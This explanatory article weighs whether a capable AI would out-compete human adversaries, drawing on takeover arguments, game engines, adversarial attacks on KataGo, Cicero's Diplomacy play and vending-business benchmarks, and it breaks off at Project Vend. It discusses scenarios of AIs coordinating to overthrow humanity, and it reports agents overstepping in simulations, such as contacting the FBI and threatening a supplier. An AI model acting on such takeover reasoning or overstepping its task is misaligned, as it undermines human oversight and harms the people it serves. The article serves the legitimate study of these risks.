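# Would a highly capable AI be a greater threat than human adversaries? Sleep, error, compassion and dependence on people

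## The claim, its parts and the human it is measured against

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. A recurring argument in the field is that a highly capable AI would be a more dangerous adversary than any person, army or government because it would not sleep, would make fewer mistakes, plan further ahead and feel no pity. Critics reply that machines fail in ways people don't, that planning far ahead helps less in the real world than in a game, and that an AI would still depend on people for electricity, computer chips and physical work. Both sides tend to speak of "humans" in general, although a lone criminal and a national army have very different weaknesses.

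Much of the recent argument concerns agents, which are AI models that act in steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, rather than only answering questions. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company with enough hardware can run a great many copies of the same model at once.

### What the claim contains

People usually mention endurance first. A computer program doesn't need sleep, food or days off, as a person does. Speed and copying belong with endurance because they also affect how much work an adversary gets through in a week. Error is separate, because a tireless worker can still be careless. Compassion, fear and law are among the things that hold people back from harm they could do. Planning means choosing today's move for its effect months or years later, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that long plans lose much of their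 value outside games. Dependence, however, counts against the AI, because a program without a body needs power, chips and physical labour, and at present it has to get them from people.

Security analysts commonly say that a threat needs capability, intent and opportunity. A locksmith can open most front doors but has no intent to rob anyone, while a burglar in prison has the skill and the intent but no opportunity. Endurance, accuracy and planning are capabilities, and none of them gives a machine a reason to attack anyone. Dependence on people affects both capability and opportunity, since whoever supplies the electricity can also cut it off.

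Compassion fits this scheme badly. A machine without compassion is not necessarily malicious, but it lacks one restraint on causing harm. If a flawed training process or a human order has already directed it at a target, no sympathy for the victim will stop it. Other restraints may, such as the training developers use to make models refuse some requests. Experiments are needed to find out whether that training holds better or worse than human conscience.

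### Where the claim comes from

An early version of the claim came from the Pentagon, as praise. *Robots at War* (Singer, 2009) quotes Gordon Johnson of the US military's Joint Forces Command on robot soldiers: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Johnson added that robots do not get hungry and do not care if the soldier next to them has just been shot. His points about hunger and forgotten orders concern endurance and error. His point about the shot soldier concerns shock and grief, which stop soldiers from fighting well, and he does not mention mercy towards the enemy.

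The evidence behind such remarks was narrow. According to Singer, robots with the same mine-detection gear as a human did the job more accurately and in about a fifth of the time, and people had to take frequent breaks from work that needs intense concentration. *The Increasing Role of Robots in National Security*, an article on US defence, also says that robots can work for long periods without fatigue dulling their perception. This evidence supports using robots to look for mines, but it is of little help in judging how they would fare against a thinking opponent. Human crews 7,500 miles away were still flying the best-known drones of that period.

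The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more systematically in chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. On the hardware side, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. Engineers can add far more processors and storage than would fit in a skull. Unlike microprocessors, brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades.

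Other advantages come from being software. Engineers can edit a program far more easily than a brain, copy it exactly, and add modules for tasks such as engineering or business strategy. Copies could share memories, so that each knows what the others learned in the past hour. A "copy clan", Bostrom's name for a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the conflicting goals that slow down large human groups.

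In his entry on reliability, Bostrom compares components, noting that neurons are less reliable than transistors. This gives little support to the claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because a program running on flawless transistors can still give the same wrong answer every time. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, comes closer to that claim by counting faulty heuristics, human-centric biases and socially motivated thinking among the handicaps of human minds. But a model that learned from human writing may have learned those biases too.

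Bostrom's list of ten advantages doesn't mention compassion. That part of the claim comes more from the campaign against autonomous weapons, whose supporters object to machines that kill without compassion. The list also has no separate entry for long-range planning, although a larger working memory and a module for business strategy would both help with it.

### Winning by numbers

Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, meaning minds far above the human level. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that the danger does not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he supposes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies of it there would be.

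The estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Whoever owns the hardware that trained the first human-level model can turn the same hardware to running copies. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates the computing power that such an AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the model and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy:

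10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a minimum, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

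The estimated number of copies depends on the ratio between two uncertain numbers: the computation needed to train the AI and the computation needed to run each copy. Karnofsky set the second at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate while keeping his training figure would reduce his 300 million copies to 30 million. He points out that using her central assumptions throughout would raise his total, since training would then take more computation too. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an overview from a careers charity, gives a range from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions, depending on the circumstances. That range runs from the workforce of a mid-sized company to the population of a large country.

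The argument in Cold Takes is explicitly about capability. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later essays. That is a fair way to examine whether an attack could succeed, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

The numbers also drew the objection that, even if they are right, an employer may not be able to use so many new workers. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly had a million extra staff would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop the newcomers from undoing each other's work. A thousand analysts would be harder to coordinate than a thousand robot labourers in a mine. Turning research into money then takes prototypes, factories, customer trials and regulators' approval, and extra researchers would not speed up most of these steps. Meanwhile, rival states would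 be racing to copy or steal the technology, so the first owner might have a monopoly for only a year or two.

Some of this objection can be answered. Scientific research may divide up well enough to need little management, more capable AIs could supervise the rest, and companies would have years of practice with weaker systems. Bostrom's copy clan is only a partial answer, because workers who share a goal still have to decide who does what. The objection seems strongest against the idea of an AI population that quickly grows rich by selling products. It is weaker for tasks that split into many small independent pieces. It also doesn't refute Karnofsky's conclusion, since a takeover might need far fewer than 300 million copies.

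By 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, was using similar quantities for the near future. *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" partly by numbers. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei bases the figure of millions on the computing clusters projected for about 2027. He compares the result to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Because Anthropic builds such models, he knows the hardware plans well and also has a commercial interest in high expectations. He adds an important caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the instances back.

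Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much higher. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if matching each firing of a neuron took a thousand sequential transistor steps, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. This is a claim about what physics permits on existing hardware, while Amodei's figure is a forecast about a particular kind of product, so the two can differ by a factor of 100 or more without contradiction.

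### Which human?

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A year has 8,760 hours, so a program that never stops runs for about 4.4 times as long as one employee works. Someone driven enough to work 16 hours every day would reduce that factor to 1.5, for as long as their health lasted.

Against a state, even the 4.4 mostly disappears, because states run shifts. The Predator drone could stay in the air for up to 24 hours, and one of the pilots Singer quotes describes going to war for 12 hours and then driving home to dinner with the children. Another crew can then take over. An air force can overcome the biological limit on how long one person can work by paying four or five salaries per post, although something is lost at each handover.

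Speed and copying are much harder to match by hiring than sleeplessness. Amodei's lower figure for AI speed is ten times human speed. An instance running without pause at that rate does the work of about 44 full-time employees, and at his upper figure about 440. No state has enough skilled staff to match millions of such instances. Sleeplessness, which popular versions of the claim emphasize most, is the smallest of the three effects.

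Organisations also reduce an AI's advantage in error, because an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a tired individual can still make more than a well-run department. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence, though superintelligent only in a limited sense. Part of their strength comes from people checking each other's work. If two reviewers each miss one mistake in ten, independently of each other, then on average only one mistake in a hundred gets past both. Copies of a single model may gain much less from checking each other, because they may well overlook the same mistakes.

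Compassion also restrains an organisation less than it restrains an individual. Most people find it hard to hurt a stranger, but an organisation can select the willing and drill the rest. This has limits, and one of Amodei's main worries is that AI would remove them. He argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocrat with obedient machines would face no such limit. If Amodei is right, an AI's lack of compassion matters most when a human ruler intends the harm.

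It helps to distinguish between kinds of human adversary. A lone person has every weakness in the claim. Amodei observes that most individual attackers are disturbed people who may lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI guiding them. A gang can divide work by skill and sleep in turns, but its members quarrel, get caught and inform on each other, so an AI with the unity of purpose on Bostrom's list would have a real advantage over it. A state has shifts, specialists, procedures and money, and it already has the electricity and physical labor that an AI would have to obtain from others.

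The fourth counterpart is AI-assisted people, who make the decisions themselves but use AI for much of the work. They are the hardest to beat, because they have the machine's stamina and speed as well as bodies, bank accounts and legal standing. They are also the most likely opponents of a hostile AI, given how widely governments and companies already use these systems. Cold Takes discusses a related hope, that AIs in many different hands would balance each other out. Karnofsky grants that this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if the AIs have goals of their own and coordinate against everyone else, because the defenders' assistants would then be on the other side. The disagreement is about whether the defenders' AI systems would stay loyal, which stamina and speed don't determine.

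Karnofsky compared AI with all of humanity combined, which no test can do. Actual contests are smaller and include games, simulated businesses, staged network attacks and a few real ones. The questions for each contest are who the human counterpart was, which human limit the machine lacked, what limited the machine instead, and what decided the outcome.

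## Chess, Go and Diplomacy: how far machine planning beats human planning

Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go for years, and people who expect AI to win real conflicts often cite those victories. But the human opponent is nearly always one person playing under a time limit without a computer, subject to every human weakness at once. Games are still a good place to begin, because nobody disputes who won and researchers can repeat a contest hundreds of times.

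### How a game engine plans

The strong engines (game-playing programs) for chess and Go combine a trained neural network with a search through possible moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, does this. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from that position.

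The search starts from the current board position and follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update its estimate of every move that led there. Go programmers call each such pass a visit. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move that looks best. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search was about as good as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than any human.

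KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network learned to predict which moves the search would select and which side would win. As the network improved, the search became more accurate, which gave the network better examples to learn from. This training needs an enormous number of games, but producing them takes only computing time, since the rules never change, both players see the whole board and every game has a clear result.

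Theory also gives a reason to expect self-play to work here. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee assumes enough computing power, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no real program reaches such a strategy and each must have weak spots somewhere.

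### Chess without a queen

Chess players have long evened out mismatches by having the stronger side start without a piece, which they call giving odds. Odds games roughly measure how much missing material better play can make up for.

The best-documented series of handicap games comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose volunteers have trained special networks for such games. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the record they set out to beat. The engine Komodo Dragon, playing without one of its knights, had won three games against grandmasters, drawn eight and lost ten. Leela's retrained network then beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang at the same handicap by six wins to one, with seven draws, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Liang won none of the ten fastest games, in which each side had three minutes plus two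 seconds a move. The developers concluded that even strong players needed more time. Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, was given more time and won an eight-game match at slow, "classical" speed by two wins to one, with five draws.

The same pattern appears when the engine gives up a rook, which is worth more than a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 games in which the engine started without a rook against club and master-level players. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. Leela played at blitz speed, up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. At the same handicap, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who are far stronger than the Jerusalem players.

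The project estimates that Leela performs about 600 points worse in classical chess than in blitz on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, on which a grandmaster has about 2,500. That estimate compares Leela's blitz performance of 2,909 against the elite with its classical performance of 2,321 against the whole Jerusalem field. But Leela did better against titled players in Jerusalem, at 2,417, which reduces the gap to about 490, close to the 500 or so that analysts usually give for ordinary chess. Extra time may therefore help people a lot against Leela, about as much as it helps them in chess generally.

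In early 2026 the handicap grew again. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, played with three minutes a side. Kaufman then added a second per move. After more than 400 further games, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had come out ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects the bot's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

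The way Leela plays suggests that these wins come from exploiting human weaknesses rather than from deeper planning. Lichess, which hosts the games, explains that the odds bots try to exploit human play instead of looking for the objectively best move. For example, they avoid trading pieces even when this worsens their position, because a simpler board would make the human's extra material easier to use. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, adds with some stated uncertainty that the bots trained against networks that imitate human players. According to the same comment, searching more than about a thousand positions made the bot play worse until recently. A longer search found the correct reply to each trap, so the bot discarded traps that a person would have fallen into.

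Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average, which gave human players many chances to make a mistake. If a player avoids a serious mistake on 99 percent of moves, and each move is independent of the others, the chance of playing 70 moves without a serious mistake is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 percent. In Jerusalem, nobody won with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with 92 percent.

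The prize rules excluded anyone suspected of using an engine. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, remarks that Leela's style of choosing the trickiest move probably works much less well against other engines. An ordinary club player with an extra queen and a chess program on a phone should beat Leela easily. The odds games measure Leela's advantage over unaided people playing quickly, and people with AI help would keep most of their extra material against it.

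### The blind spot in KataGo

Wang and colleagues asked whether a superhuman Go engine has flaws that a much weaker player could exploit. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the engine KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't look inside the network. In the games themselves, it could only place stones or pass.

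Their first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass when the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

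This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search therefore helped KataGo somewhat, but far less than one would expect. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary played Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

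Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper calls a Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and tried the method himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The method worked on other engines too, including some whose networks he had never practised against.

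Finding the flaw took a lot of computing. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but the researchers who found the flaw knew of nobody who had exploited it before. The exploit was still simple enough for a person to learn from game records.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer trained it against the attack by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, at 65,536 visits per move. Another used a completely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of games against the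 December 2023 version, though at only 512 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two other defences. They ran a nine-round arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. To test whether KataGo's network design was at fault, they also built a Go engine on a transformer, a different kind of network, but it lost 78 percent of games to a cyclic attack. People handle all these rings easily, but a program that plays only against itself may never see the positions it misjudges, which leaves self-play training as a likely cause.

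The defences made attacks harder. A new adversary that beat the arms-race defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took less effort than finding it. Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but by 2024 nobody had managed this, even though Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves.

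### Diplomacy, where players need allies

Unlike chess and Go, Diplomacy involves alliances. In this board game about Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at the same time. Promises aren't binding, and because the players start out roughly equal, it's hard to get ahead without another player's help.

Self-play breaks down here. Bakhtin and colleagues, a team at Meta, had earlier built a program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy, and it did badly in games with several people. It had learned habits that made sense among copies of itself and that human allies found strange. Their answer was Cicero (2022), which joined a language model trained on messages from some 40,000 human games to a planner that stays close to human behaviour. The planner predicts each player's strategy by assuming that the player tries to maximise

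U = u − λ · D(π, τ)

where u is the result the player can expect from strategy π, and D measures how far π strays from τ, the way people usually play in that position after that conversation. The number λ sets the price of straying. With a large λ the planner predicts habit, and with a small one it predicts self-interest. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own moves than for predicting other people's, so it could depart from custom when custom was a mistake.

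In 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players that they were facing a program. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points, against 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Reporters praised its negotiating and trickery.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether negotiation helped Cicero win. They ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that a bot was present. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they planned. If a player then made a move that was not in their plan but that another player had suggested, the researchers counted it as persuasion.

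Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but that overstates its advantage because copies of it filled every seat that no human took, 99 of 168 in all. If Cicero and the humans had been equally good, it would have been expected to win about 14 games, still well below 20. People also did far worse than Cicero with some countries. As Austria, they finished with an average of one supply centre (the territories that decide the game), while Cicero finished with nearly eight.

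Cicero was less persuasive than people. Its suggestions changed a human's moves 10.9 percent of the time, while people's suggestions to each other did so 21.1 percent of the time. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres to a player's expected total, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This supports the paper's claim that tactics won the games, but the silent copies in this test faced only other copies, and a silent player among humans might have found no allies.

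Cicero also broke commitments less often than people did. The researchers' software found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5 percent of messages between humans. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, so the exact rates are unreliable. The low rate fits Cicero's design, which based each message on the moves it was planning at the time. Cicero could still mislead an ally by changing its plan later.

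People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked as lies about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150) and about 2 percent of their messages to other humans (45 of 2,276). They also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although its record didn't justify this. An AI that needed human partners outside the game might meet the same distrust.

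Cicero is weak evidence that machines win by planning far ahead, because it considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how its words would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was also small by later standards, so we can infer little about newer systems from its poor record at persuasion.

### General language models at the board

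KataGo and Leela can only play games, whereas worries about AI adversaries mostly concern general models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 against solver programs that never lost a game in the test. No model drew a single game of chess or Connect Four. At noughts and crosses, which any careful child can draw, OpenAI's o1 drew 70 percent of its games and several models drew 10 percent or fewer. Only three models could finish a minimal version of Diplomacy.

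The chess result is weaker evidence against these models than their failures at noughts and crosses, since a grandmaster would also struggle to draw with a top engine. But the models are now outdated, and improvement was visible within months. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models did best and smaller ones played adequately. The study compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against good human players.

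A general model's own strength at chess may not matter much for judging how dangerous it is, because an agent with a command line can run a chess engine, just as a person can. But it has no such engine for situations in which nobody has written down the rules.

### From the board to a conflict

Some writers think that lessons from games apply readily to conflict. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that an AI could take control without godlike powers, just by making slightly better decisions consistently. It uses the team video game Dota 2 as an example, and supposes that a team's odds of winning triple with every 1,500 rating points a player gains. Going from an average rating of about 2,000 to the maximum of about 14,000 takes eight such gains, and 3⁸ gives odds of 6,561 to 1.

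Eight steps are a large advantage, though. With a one-step advantage, the stronger side still loses a quarter of the games. The argument works better for contests made up of many small rounds. Someone who wins 55 percent of independent rounds will win a best-of-101 match about 84 percent of the time, and in that setting a machine that never gets tired or careless would have a real advantage. But the rounds have to be independent, and they weren't for KataGo, which was better than people at nearly everything in Go but lost repeatedly to the same trick.

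Lack of practice is a bigger obstacle. Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice in it, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom meets any of them. Gerras and Hill argue from this that the military overrates human commanders' instincts, and they expect AI to rival those instincts. They point out that simple statistical formulas have long matched or beaten experts in noisy settings, and that a machine can survive mistakes that would kill an officer.

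They have a point about the commanders, but the same three conditions made self-play work. A military AI could fight a million simulated wars overnight, but it would learn to win in the simulator, which may differ from the next real war in ways nobody has noticed. Software is a partial exception, because an attacker can often copy a program and practise on the copy any number of times.

Fixed rules separate these games from real conflict more than hidden information does. Wang and colleagues note that programs trained by other methods have beaten professionals at poker and coped with Stratego, a game of concealed pieces with a far larger tree of possible games than Go. But a losing chess player can't switch off the opponent or bring in a third army. Leela gets its turn to move whatever the handicap, while an AI that loses its electricity in a real conflict can no longer act.

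Board games may understate the danger in one respect. Players alternate, so a faster player can think more about each move but gets no extra moves. Outside games, an opponent that acts ten times as fast can act ten times before anyone responds, unless it has to wait for people or machinery. Awonder Liang's match against Leela hints at how much speed could matter, though it was short. He lost six of the ten fastest games and none of the four slower ones.

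A hostile AI would probably have blind spots too. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by playing a copy of it over and over, but people trying to stop a hostile AI might have no copy to practise on and only one attempt. If they did find a flaw, every instance of the model would probably have it.

Each of these games also lasted a few hours at most, and the rules stayed the same throughout. Board games therefore don't test Barak and Edelman's doubt about long plans, which concerns months and years in which prices, people and rules change.

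## Running a business for months: long-term plans outside games

Running a company tests long-range planning better than a board game does, because results arrive late. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that an AI's advantage shrinks as its plans get longer. They still expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with goals set years ahead.

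### The case against long plans

Barak and Edelman compare a hostile AI with AI-assisted people, not with people alone. They call assistants that write code or secure networks short-term AI, because someone can judge each piece of work when it is finished. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. A strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. People would lose control only if long-term AI were so much better in several important fields that anyone using only short-term AI fell badly behind.

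Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because prediction gets harder with distance. In weather forecasting, heavy computation improves forecasts days to weeks ahead. Further ahead, forecasts drift towards the average and complex models lose their advantage over simple ones. They see the same pattern in economic forecasting, and cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can, and to work on those in between.

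Beyond some point, greater skill could do little to extend a forecast. Suppose that any error in a forecast doubles every three days. A forecaster who measures the present a thousand times more accurately than a rival can then forecast only about 30 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 30 days. Errors in forecasts about companies and countries may not grow this way, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that such systems meet the mathematical definition of chaos. To test this directly, researchers could have people and machines forecast the same kinds of events a week, a year and ten years ahead. A contest that lasts one season covers only the shorter part of that range.

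It is also hard to train a program to carry out long-term plans. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for the result of a series of actions. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 percent of 100-step attempts reach the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps does. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way, could return to an earlier position and try another move, but a program running a company can't go back and try a different decision. Trainers could reward intermediate results such as monthly profit, but that would teach the program to pursue those results instead of long-term success.

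Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. An AI adviser has to explain how a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, would improve something the executive can measure, such as market share. An AI executive might follow a plan that has no such explanation, as a chess engine might give up its queen because of a vast tree of moves and replies. The owners would have to trust the plan blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would. They conclude that an AI engineer may well dominate an unaided human engineer, while an AI executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

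Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, higher than about 80 percent of men. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, higher than about 88 percent, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

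The scores are weak evidence for such a large claim. Medical schools select heavily on academic results, while companies choose executives for many other reasons, so the gap may reflect how people get each job. Barak and Edelman answer that firms paying such salaries would hire cleverer executives if it helped. But lawyers and judges, whose work they count as shorter-range, scored 0.9, about the same as the heads of large firms. Executives' scores also rose with firm size, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, which fits poorly with the idea that cognitive skill matters less in bigger decisions. Differences between Swedish men are also little guide to how well an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than any of them would do as an executive.

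### Three replies

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one plan that people can't match. One such plan would be enough, but the AI would have to recognise it in advance, and the limits on prediction apply to that too. The objection is stronger when failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, because the AI can then try many plans and keep whichever works.

Another reader pointed out that scientists and engineers also plan for years. Executives often aim at the next quarter, and politicians at the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Barak and Edelman could reply that other mathematicians can check a finished proof however long it took, but nobody could have checked Hamilton's decision to pursue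 that route. An AI that was very good at research would therefore need to be good at some long-term bets.

An AI with no better judgement than people could also win on speed and numbers. If it can revise its plan every day, it needs to predict only a little way ahead. The human executive's advisers would be just as fast, but if a person has to understand and approve each decision, the firm moves at that person's pace. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that human-engine teams used to beat engines alone at chess. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once engines grew much stronger, presumably because the human no longer added anything. The disagreement is over whether human executives would also become unnecessary, and AI-run businesses offer some evidence.

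### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, simulate a business in which each task is easy but staying organised is hard. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It emails wholesalers, sets prices and instructs a second program that stocks the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, variety, weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

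For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The other seven models did worse than the person, and four of them lost money. The person completed only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini kept selling until day 86 on average, so its narrow lead may come from playing longer. One player is also very little evidence about people in general.

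Sonnet's results varied widely between runs, which its average does not show. In its best run, it tracked stock and daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. In its worst run, it made no sales and ended with $476.

Most failures began when the model assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of their delivery date, when they were due later that day. Its order to restock then produced an error. A person would probably have waited or looked again. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50 over goods that had in fact arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

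None of these models could get tired, yet all of them did less as time went on, with a marked drop after about 120 simulated days. Backlund and Petersson checked whether full memories caused this. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models the date when memory filled was barely correlated with the date when sales stopped. Giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a larger memory made its results worse. A program that doesn't need sleep can still lack endurance, because it can spend months repeating one error.

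Newer models have largely overcome this weakness in the simulation. Andon Labs' second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores models only on the money in the bank at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its leaderboard in September 2026, turning $500 into $15,515 on average, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The leaderboard gives a margin of about 7 percent around Astra's average, which is too small for even one of its runs to have collapsed as Sonnet's did. But newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235, below its predecessor.

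The comparison with people is less clear. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. Epoch AI concludes that the best models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But a person playing through the whole year might get bored or forget orders, and so earn less than the estimate. The $844 that a person earned came from the easier first version.

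Final balances also do little to explain why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes in a review of several tests of AI-run shops. In a vending business, most decisions show results within days or weeks, so a model can do well by restocking on time and haggling over prices. The 2026 results are good evidence that models can stay organised for a simulated year, but much weaker evidence about strategies that nobody can judge until years later.

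### Real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the experiment to the company's San Francisco lunchroom, where the customers were employees who liked to cause trouble. In the first phase, Anthropic put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small fridge and some baskets. Staff from Andon Labs restocked them and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

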